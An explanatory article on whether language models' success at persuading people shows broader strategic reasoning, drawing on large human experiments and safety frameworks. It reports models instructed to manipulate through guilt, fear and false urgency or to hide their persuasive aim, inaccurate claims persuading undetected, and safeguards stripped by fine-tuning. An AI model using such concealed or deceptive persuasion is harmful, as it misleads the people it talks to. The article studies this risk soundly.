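# Does persuasion ability in language models imply broader strategic reasoning?

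## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers have tested how well the models persuade voters, believers in conspiracy theories, shoppers and potential charity donors, and the models have done well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that leading models shifted people's political opinions further than elite competitive debaters did, including world champions. In another of their experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children.

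A person who could do this would seem a shrewd strategist, someone who understands the other side, plans a few moves ahead and foresees the results of a deal. Whether the models' success shows any of these abilities depends heavily on what "persuasion" and "strategic reasoning" mean, and even more on what "implies" means.

### Language models, training and reasoning

During pre-training, a language model processes billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its internal settings until it predicts well how people use language. Some of those examples are attempts to persuade. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) note that a model could learn strong argument, rhetoric and emotional language just by imitating such text.

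Post-training follows, and its most important part for persuasion is reinforcement learning, which is training on a score. The model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure changes the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the score may reflect what human raters prefer, or it may come from a check on correctness, as with a maths problem. Jones and Bergen observe that developers can also reward a model directly for text that persuades its readers. A score covers only what has happened by the time it is recorded, so a score recorded at the end of a ten-minute chat does not favour a good result a month later. The horizon of the training is how far ahead the counted outcomes lie. Short horizons make training easier because feedback comes quickly and in large amounts.

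A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without the extra step immediately answered "sugar cube" and justified that answer. The reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the bean. "Reasoning" here describes how the model works, so a reasoning model may or may not be good at dealing with other people. Kader and Lee (2024) note in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* that skill at mathematics or coding does not by itself bring strategic skill.

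### Persuasion as a measured effect

In a persuasion experiment, a persuader tries to change the mind or choice of a target. Jones and Bergen define persuasion as influence that works through the target's own thinking or decision-making and that the target could in principle resist. This definition excludes coercion but includes both honest argument and manipulation. Many definitions also require the persuader to intend the change, which is hard to apply to language models because scholars disagree about whether models have intentions or beliefs. Experimenters can avoid this problem by looking only at whether the target's mind or choice changed.

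Persuasion is often measured as a change of attitude. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) follows the social psychologists Eagly and Chaiken in defining this as a change in the direction or strength of someone's evaluation of an object, an idea or a policy. Other experiments measure intentions or actions, which can differ, since people who intend to donate may not do so. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) allows for all three kinds of outcome in coding its seven studies.

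The persuasive effect is the change in agreement that the conversation caused, which experimenters measure against a control group. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, when elite debaters argued for a policy, their targets' agreement with it ended up 8.3 percentage points higher than that of people who had chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders' effect was 4.6 points larger than the debaters'.

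These numbers are differences between group averages, so we can't tell from them how the persuader produced the effect. Jones and Bergen list three ways persuasive behaviour can arise in a model. The pre-training text may have contained examples of it, developers may have rewarded it, or the model may have learned what sort of text usually follows an instruction to persuade someone. In any of these cases, the model might have planned carefully or not at all. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, raise the same problem about open-ended persuasion experiments, where a model can succeed by using memorised arguments, classical rhetorical technique or facts that are new to the target.

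A large persuasive effect may also be partly due to the listener. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute, pointed out that an argument's persuasiveness depends on who reads it, what they thought beforehand and the context in which they read it. A persuasive effect is therefore specific to the persuader, the audience and the setting, and further argument is needed to infer an ability inside the model from it.

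### Strategic reasoning and its parts

Strategic reasoning is choosing actions by working out, over several steps, how others will respond and what will follow. Kader and Lee define it similarly, as choosing the best course by predicting and adapting to what others do. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasizes foresight, meaning anticipating the other side's actions and weighing how they affect one's own decisions.

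Kader and Lee gave language models a guessing game that shows the idea in a very simple form. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who assumes that the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks about 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way picks two-thirds of 33, or about 22. A player who takes *k* such steps of reasoning about the others' reasoning picks 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which shrinks towards 0 as *k* grows. Once everybody picks 0, nobody gains by picking anything else.

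The basic version of the game ends after one move, though, so it tests how deeply a player reasons about others but not how well they plan over time. Selling and negotiating involve both. For these, it helps to split strategic reasoning into three abilities. The first is modelling the target, which means working out what this particular person knows, believes and wants. Psychologists call the general ability theory of mind. The second is planning several moves ahead within the conversation, such as asking a question now to prepare for an argument three messages later. The third is reasoning about the consequences of the target's agreement for the target, for other people and for the persuader's later dealings with either.

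Some of the literature supports distinguishing the ability to model other agents from the ability to make strategic decisions. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) treats a model of other agents' beliefs and intentions as the basis for strategic decisions. Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023), in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, likewise got models to play simple games by showing them worked examples of reasoning about states, values and beliefs. On this view, a system could model other agents well and still have little strategic ability. A salesman, for example, may read his customers well and steer their conversations, yet give no thought to what his promises will cost the firm next year. Conversely, a chess program can search many moves deep without modelling its particular opponent, by assuming that the opponent will find the best reply.

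Suppose a company puts a language model in its website's chat window and tells it to sell yearly subscriptions to a photo-editing program. A visitor wants to touch up the pictures from her sister's wedding, and the model succeeds if she buys a subscription. It might give her the same brisk, accurate account of the program's features that it gives everybody. It might also ask what annoys her about her current program and build its case on her answer, which would take some modelling of the target and perhaps some planning. If she subscribes, the company's sales record won't show which approach the model used.

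Now the company tells the model to sell the subscription only to customers who will keep it, without refunds or complaints. The wedding pictures will be finished in a few weeks, and after that the visitor will be paying for a program she never opens. If she buys, she is likely to send an irritated email asking for her money back. To do well under the new instruction, the model has to find out how long she will need the program and predict how she will later feel about the purchase, and sometimes it has to talk a willing buyer out of buying. This goal needs foresight, unlike the simple goal, because it depends on what happens after the chat ends. The company could supply some of that foresight itself by writing the model a rule about short projects.

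### Three readings of "implies"

"Persuasion implies strategic reasoning" can mean at least three different things:

1. Persuasion *requires* strategic reasoning: no persuader succeeds without it.
2. Persuasion is *evidence* of strategic reasoning: a persuasive model is more likely to have it than an unpersuasive one.
3. The two *rise together* across models: models that score higher on one tend to score higher on the other.

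Persuasion can require an ability even if higher persuasion scores don't go with more of that ability or provide new evidence of it. For example, persuading in writing requires some command of grammar, but today's leading chatbots all write grammatical English. Among them, a higher persuasion score need not go with better grammar, and learning that one of them persuades well gives no new information about its grammar. Some part of strategic reasoning, such as a rough idea of what the target wants, could likewise be necessary up to a modest level that every current model has reached and make no difference beyond it.

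Persuasion ability can also be evidence of planning without requiring it. Suppose, as an invented example, that fifty of a hundred models can plan, and that forty of the planners and twenty of the others persuade well. Planning is not required, because those twenty persuade well without it. But forty of the sixty good persuaders can plan, so a good persuasion score raises the chance that a model can plan from one in two to two in three. A single clear counterexample can refute the claim that persuasion requires planning. Moore and colleagues offer one for planning that depends on a model of the target's mind, since a language model that did no better than chance at a task designed to require such planning still persuaded people. The claim that persuasion is evidence of planning can hold despite any number of such cases, as long as good persuaders that can plan outnumber them.

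The two abilities could also rise together without either contributing to the other. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models were better at persuading a small language model that played the target. Gausen reported the same trend with human targets in a study of 77,000 people. If planning ability also grows with model size, the two will be correlated even if no model ever uses a plan to persuade anyone. A model's persuasion score would then be a hint about its planning ability, but it might add nothing for someone who already knew the model's size. Post-training could also weaken the correlation. Gausen reported that certain post-training methods made small, open models as persuasive as frontier models, and there is no obvious reason why such training should improve planning by the same amount, or at all.

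Because strategic reasoning has several parts, each reading of the question has several versions, and one version can be true while another is false. For example, persuasion might require a rough model of the target but be no evidence of foresight about refunds. The goal also matters, since selling the yearly subscription may require much less than selling it to the right people.

### Why the answer matters

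Developers and governments that test new models for dangerous abilities have to decide which abilities to test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives an early, non-exhaustive list. It has separate entries for persuasion and manipulation, for long-horizon planning, and for political strategy, which it describes as the social modelling and planning an actor needs to gain influence among many other actors. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also treats persuasion as a separate risk area. It tests persuasion on human participants and simulated voters, and general reasoning with standard benchmarks.

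If persuasion ability strongly implied strategic ability, separate tests for the two would be largely unnecessary. Testers could treat a high persuasion score as a warning of planning ability, and they could get that warning quickly, because a persuasion experiment takes minutes per participant while the consequences of a long plan may take months to show. If the implication fails, a model can be highly persuasive but weak at planning, and the two abilities need separate tests. A tester who relied on persuasion scores alone might then overestimate the planning ability of a persuasive model and miss the planning ability of a model that persuades poorly.

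A persuasive model that cannot plan could still cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, but they note that the user can sometimes supply one that the model lacks. For example, a fraudster who already has a plan may need the model only to talk to the victims.

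## How persuasion is measured in language models

Gausen lists five ways to measure how a model influences people. Testers can check whether it refuses to influence them, run automated conversations between it and a simulated user, ask experts to attack it, monitor the chat logs of a released model, or run a randomised experiment with human participants. Cost and effort rise roughly in that order, and testers mostly use the first two. Her team at the AI Security Institute still treats the randomised experiment as the gold standard, because an automated test can show that a model writes persuasive-looking arguments but not whether they change anybody's mind.

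### The before-and-after experiment

The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Each participant rates their agreement with a claim or policy from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each participant at random to a persuasive conversation or a neutral one.
3. The participant chats with the model, usually for a few minutes.
4. The participant gives the rating again, and the researchers compare how much the two groups changed.

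The neutral conversation serves as a control because ratings can change for reasons other than persuasion. Participants in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gave an average rating of 50.06 before their chat and 60.73 after it. Part of such a rise could come from answering the same question twice, or from guessing what the researchers hope to see. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), half of the twelve topics concerned people's dealings with chatbots, so merely using a chatbot might also have changed opinions about them. Its control participants therefore chatted with the model too, but about travel.

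Suppose, as an invented example, that six people rate a plan to make buses free for teenagers. Three of them talk to a model that argues for the plan. Their ratings go from 30, 50 and 70 to 45, 60 and 78, so their average rises from 50 to 61. The other three talk to the same model about gardening, and their ratings go from 35, 50 and 65 to 38, 52 and 69, an average rise from 50 to 53. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two rises:

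(61 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 8 points

We can't tell from this average which of the three people the model persuaded. The person who went from 70 to 78 might have moved up a few points anyway.

Real experiments need hundreds or thousands of people, because opinions vary so much that a small difference between groups can easily be luck. Adjusting for each person's first rating greatly reduces the number needed. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, the control group's first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.94, so the first rating accounts for all but about 12% (1 − 0.94²) of the variation in the second. An experiment that adjusts for the first rating therefore needs only about 12% as many participants to reach the same precision.

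Measuring persuasion more precisely doesn't show how the model persuaded someone. Most experiments don't establish what the model knew about its target or whether it used that knowledge, so they score persuasion the same whether it came from planning or from stock arguments.

A shift in opinion doesn't show that a model was trying to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face*, conversations with the models changed people's opinions even though the models had no explicit instructions to persuade anyone.

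Some researchers measure persuasion again after a delay. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about fifty people talked to a chatbot that argued about moral questions and to a neutral one. On an index of proportional change in their ratings, the difference between the two chatbots was 0.11 immediately after the conversation and 0.13 two weeks later. The sample was small, and the later result only just reached statistical significance. Such a follow-up measures a downstream consequence, which the ordinary design does not measure. But a lasting effect does not show that the model foresaw it, since people can also remember a good stock argument.

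### What the persuader has to beat

The size of an effect depends on what the control group does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Instead of having a conversation, the control group flipped over cards with information that favoured one side, as the model did in the other groups. Comparing the model with a neutral chat tests whether it changes minds. Comparing it with one-sided cards is a harder test, because talking to the model must change more minds than reading a slanted summary. Effects measured against these two baselines are therefore not comparable.

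Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind report their results as odds ratios, as does the company in its safety documents. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives 3.6 as the model's highest odds ratio for changing beliefs, compared with a baseline without AI. If, for illustration, 20 in 100 people in the baseline group changed their minds, their odds would be 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9, or about 47 in 100 people, which is a large increase but well short of 3.6 times as many.

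Human persuaders are another possible baseline, as in the contest between AI and elite debaters. Such a comparison shows how a model ranks against skilled people, but a win would not show that the model plans better than they do. The debaters may have relied on well-worn arguments, or they may have planned carefully and lost to a simpler approach.

Akbulut and colleagues also examined the tactics the model used. In one group, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but didn't mention the tactics, and told it not to deceive. A second language model then counted the tactics in the public-policy conversations. How often the first model used them did not consistently predict how many people it persuaded. On public policy, the model was about equally persuasive under both sets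 of instructions, and more persuasive than the cards.

Transcripts show more about a model's reasoning than ratings do, because a reader can see whether the model asked a question and then used the answer. Counting tactics is much less informative. A model may appeal to guilt because it expects this particular listener to respond to it, or because charity appeals in its training text often use guilt, and the count would be the same in both cases.

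### From opinions to actions

Participants can answer on a slider without committing to anything, so experimenters also record what people do, to get closer to measuring real persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), for instance, participants selected a book. Akbulut and colleagues let participants sign a petition, donate part of their bonus to a cause, invest it, or spend it on a trial of a food supplement. Participants didn't know that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

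Beliefs and actions did not always change together. On public policy, people who had talked to the model changed their beliefs and agreed to sign petitions more often than people who had read the cards, but donations did not clearly differ. On finance, they changed their beliefs and staked their bonus more often, but the number who asked to see an adviser did not clearly differ. On health, the model changed some beliefs but neither of the two behaviours.

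In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both attitudes and actions. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, and collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Each participant used seven-point scales to rate their support for a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear war, pig farming or child poverty, and for the organisation behind it. A leading model then talked with them for about seven minutes, under instructions to get them to sign and to conceal that aim. A control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Afterwards everyone could sign the petition on a separate website with their name and email address, and the researchers counted as signers only people who completed every step.

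The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The effects on giving were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation an extra 4.9% of their bonus, or about 8 pence. They were also 11.3 points more likely to leave money with the organisation when they had the chance to switch it to another charity. In the second experiment, participants were 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25-pence donation to the organisation.

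The researchers then asked whether the versions of the persuader that changed attitudes most also won the most signatures. The first experiment tested 15 versions, combining each of five models with each of three kinds of instruction. The correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relation. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

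Although thousands of people took part, each correlation was calculated across conditions, so the first has only 15 data points and the second only 8. The standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.5 to 0.55 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. Random error in each condition's estimate also pulls the correlations towards zero. The results are therefore evidence against a near-perfect match between attitudes and signing, but a moderate link remains quite possible.

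The findings about information are better evidence that changing attitudes differs from getting people to sign. Across conditions, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but not with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In the first experiment, an instruction to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions, but the increases in signing were similar (12 and 13 points).

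The second experiment compared eight strategies, all of which increased signing. One told the model to stir empathy and outrage. Others had it help the person plan when and how to act, describe them as someone who acts on their values, ask them for increasingly large commitments, or get them to imagine regretting doing nothing. Two relied on information, one about the issue and the other about how much a single person's action achieves. The last described all of these strategies and let the model choose among them as it went along.

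Presenting facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but produced the fewest signatures, at 16.2 points. The combined strategy produced the most, at 23.7 points, followed by planning when and how to act (21.2) and the ladder of commitments (20.6). The strategies differed by at most 7.5 points, so the choice of strategy mattered much less for signing than for attitudes.

In the ladder of commitments, the persuader asks for agreement on a shared value in order to ask for a pledge later. The researchers supplied this multi-step plan in the instructions, so the model needed some skill to carry it out but didn't have to devise it. The combined strategy left more to the model and beat the best single strategy by 2.5 points, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right technique for each person and how much came from using several techniques on everybody.

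Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects the difference between persuasion and mobilisation in politics. In their exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Someone who already wants the government to protect trees may need only a prompt and a form to fill in. The researchers also point out that participants were paid for their attention, and that signing a petition takes little effort compared with getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

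A behavioural measure has one clear advantage for studying strategic reasoning, because it brings the test closer to a goal someone might actually plan for. But it still measures an outcome, and a signature seven minutes into a conversation does not show whether the model considered the organisation's later emails or how the signer would feel about receiving them.

### Models as targets, and tests of willingness

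Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and some topics are too dangerous to try on them, so developers have often tested whether one model can persuade another. OpenAI used two games for this in the system cards, or safety documents, that it published with new models in late 2024 and early 2025. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist who tries to get money from another model. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without the other working out the word.

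MakeMeSay seems to test planning more than a debate about bus fares does. To make someone say the codeword "river", the persuader has to steer the conversation towards landscapes or fishing and hide the reason. But a win may be luck if the codeword is common, and a con artist in MakeMePay may succeed just by asking a compliant model for a donation. Moore and colleagues designed the game MindGames so that stock arguments would not be enough, which makes success in it stronger evidence of planning.

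A third OpenAI test, ChangeMyView, took its name and material from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Human judges rated the persuasiveness of replies written by people and by models. A model's score was the probability that a random one of its replies would be rated higher than a random human reply. The test therefore measured how persuasive a single written argument seemed to a judge. It included no conversation in which a model could plan ahead, and the person who had posted the opinion took no part.

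Researchers disagree about how well a simulated target can stand in for a person. Jones and Bergen cite work by Khan and colleagues in which language models' judgements of persuasiveness agreed fairly well with people's. Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation succeeds only if a human being changes their view, and that a test with simulated users is no better than the simulation. Both can be right, since a model may judge arguments fairly well without accurately simulating how a stubborn person would respond to them.

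Simulated targets are useful in research on planning because an experimenter can set exactly what the target knows and wants, which they would have to guess with a human, and then check whether the persuader finds it out. However, the persuader may do well by exploiting quirks of the language model playing the target, and that skill may not carry over to people.

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) presents the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model is willing to try to persuade, rather than whether it succeeds. One model receives instructions to persuade, a second plays a user with an initial belief, and a third reads the conversation and decides whether the first made an attempt. The 600 topics range from "Cake is better than pie" to conspiracy theories and encouragement to kidnap people.

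All the models the researchers tested tried to persuade on harmless topics, and many did so on harmful ones. GPT-4o refused on 10% to 40% of the clearly harmful topics. After the researchers trained it on harmful examples to remove its safeguards, it almost never refused. Google changed Gemini 2.5 after the researchers reported their findings, and the model's willingness to persuade on extreme topics fell by more than 50 percentage points.

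Those two changes show why willingness is a poor guide to ability. Training can quickly switch refusals on or off while leaving a model's knowledge of arguments, and any capacity it has for planning, largely unchanged. The evaluator also counts attempts even when they are clumsy. A high score on this test means that safeguards are weak, but a very capable model may score low because it declines to help. A careful refusal could involve more thought about consequences than compliance does, but a model can also learn to refuse a list of topics by rote.

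### Persuasion as a tracked risk

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company monitors severe risks, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list. OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

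Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the decision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objecting that persuasion was no longer even a research category, OpenAI's label for risks that it studies but does not yet track. Long-range autonomy did become a research category, so OpenAI handles long tasks and persuasion under entirely different procedures. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

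The framework may change again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. But when OpenAI assessed its Astra model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 framework.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the category. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that it could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory and recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches it, partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend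 itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its odds ratio of 3.6, did not reach the lower, early-warning threshold.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among the dual-use capabilities it assesses, next to weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has taken a different course. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, set capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, with none for persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues do count Anthropic among the developers whose public documents have mentioned manipulation or something close to it.

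Google's definition is based on outcomes, which is probably right for a safety threshold, because a voter is equally misled whether the model used a stock argument or a clever plan. But since a model could cross the threshold using stock arguments, crossing it would be weak evidence of strategic reasoning.

### Is persuasion one ability?

The experiments give several reasons to doubt that "persuasion ability" is a single quantity. Changing attitudes and getting signatures seem to require different methods. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a summary of the Google DeepMind experiments, that success in one domain did not predict success in another, and that the model was least effective on health. Results also differed between countries for every outcome in every domain. Gausen distinguishes persuasion from two other forms of influence, deception and relationship-seeking,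 but notes that they often occur together, as when a model uses rapport it has built to make its case.

This doesn't quite settle whether persuasion is a single ability, because one ability can produce uneven results. A pupil who gets 80% in mathematics and 50% in chemistry may have taken a harder chemistry exam. To find out whether the two subjects draw on a common ability, a psychologist would test many pupils and see whether those who do well in one also do well in the other. Akbulut and colleagues tested one model in three domains, the equivalent of one pupil taking three exams. They can show that Gemini 3 Pro persuades less well about supplements than about investments, but not whether a model better than Gemini at one would also be better at the other.

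Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to testing whether different measures of persuasion correlate across models, since their first experiment used five models. But their 15 conditions vary the instructions as well as the model, so the correlation across conditions could be low even if the better models were better on every measure. A proper test would give a few dozen models the same instructions and measure how well each one changes attitudes, obtains signatures and purchases, and plays a game such as MakeMeSay. High correlations between the results would justify speaking of one persuasion ability. If the correlations were low, questions such as whether better persuaders also plan better would need a separate answer for each measure.

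## What makes a model persuasive

Researchers can learn something about how a model persuades by changing one thing at a time. If slowing the model down removes its lead over human persuaders, the lead depended on speed or the amount it wrote. If telling it about the person it is trying to persuade hardly helps, it was already persuading well without that information. Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues at the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute have run the largest experiments of this kind.

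### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al.) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. In the first three, a persuader argued for one of ten British policy positions in a text chat with a median length of 14 minutes. Nobody told the targets whether they were talking to a person or a model. The AI persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were told to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research.

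The researchers recruited three groups of strong human opponents for the main experiment. The first was roughly the best tenth of 1,154 ordinary people who had competed to change minds in a four-round tournament. The second was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third was 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

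| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Expertise helped the human persuaders little. The debaters had competed for almost nine years on average but did only about one point better than the tournament winners, who had no professional training. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners. If debating at that level teaches people to think ahead in an argument, that skill didn't help much here, though a short text chat may leave little room for it. Individual persuaders also differed little. The researchers estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments, and the largest was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the models' average.

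The fourth experiment measured donations, because a change in attitudes may not change behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each target had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the model, and those who gave donated more.

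The model's instructions included only one strategy, explaining concretely what a donation achieves. Still, the targets rated the model above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in a questionnaire, with the widest gap for helping them plan when and how to give. These ratings are weak evidence that the model added techniques of its own because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, people who feel convinced may rate everything about their partner more highly.

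### Slowing the model down

In the first experiment, the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The models' replies averaged 294 words and started in less than a second. The models produced text far faster than any person could. The chat rules may have widened the gap, since the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while the target was writing.

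In the second experiment, the researchers tried to narrow the gap between the debaters and the AI, partly by training the debaters. They brought 43 of them back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the target, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which may have been due to chance.

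To handicap the AI, the researchers limited the models to human speed and length. Speed was easy to control, but models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the planned conversations already collected, the next day's limit was

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose the aim is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample. The next limit is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. The slowed models' messages ended up averaging 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds.

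The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), while the unrestricted AI beat the slowed AI by 4.2 points. AI's lead over the best human persuaders therefore seems to have depended on throughput. The test changed speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects.

The targets' ratings suggest that slowing the AI mainly made it less informative. Ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much the target had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points.

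### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). Because the relationship is logarithmic, going from 5 claims to 10 is associated with the same gain as going from 20 to 40.

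The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number did, and targets were bad at noticing inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of 0.05 with the target's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The researchers suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade better. Each claim might persuade the target a little more. The target might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items. Or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that this target finds convincing.

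None of these requires a plan, and the last reduces the need to model the target. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a new tram line, and any given resident will respond to only one of them. A human persuader with time for three arguments has a 30% chance of hitting the right one by guessing, so they benefit from finding out what the resident cares about. A model that can lay out all ten in a minute doesn't need to find out. High throughput can thus replace the kind of thinking about the target that strategic reasoning would involve.

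Human persuaders who paid more attention to the target didn't do better either. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, on the target's values, or on open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts.

But volume can't be the whole explanation. Without its advantage in speed and length, the AI still did as well as coached debaters who had reached the top of international competition. It was limited to 55 words at a time, so it had to leave out most of what it could have written. The R² of 0.89 describes averages over whole groups of conversations and doesn't show how a persuader chose one claim over another. A count of claims treats twelve that answer a resident's worry about noise the same as twelve from a leaflet.

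The claim counts also make it puzzling that the slowed AI only tied with the coached debaters. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, from roughly 3 per conversation to roughly 4.6, while the slowed AI made about 12, or 2.6 times as many. For the AI, making 37 claims instead of 12, about three times as many, went with a gain of 4.2 points. If claims worked the same way for everyone, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by three to four points.

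This rough calculation from group averages suggests that the debaters persuaded more per claim than AI did. The researchers' own statistical model weakly supports this. When it includes the slowed AI, it estimates that people are 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. The debaters may have picked claims that suited the target, or a few claims in a short message may be easier to take in than many.

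An experiment could separate the effect of choosing claims for each person from the effect of the number of claims by giving some people claims that a model had written for someone else. If they changed their minds as much as people who received claims written for them, the model's choice of claims for each person would not have mattered.

### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the targets again. In the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated their agreement a second time, a median of 10 months after their conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to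 give about four and a half months later. The researchers had registered their plans for the four experiments in advance, but not their plan for this follow-up.

The remaining 1.9 points make it less likely that people had just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, which counts against the explanation that its long, rapid messages worked by leaving people no time to think of objections. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last as well, so if that explanation were right, AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' effect.

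Still, about six-sevenths of the effect had disappeared. A campaign that needs votes ten months from now would gain little from one conversation, so it would have to decide whom to contact again, when, and with what message. No persuader in these experiments had to make strategic decisions like these.

### Size, training and instructions

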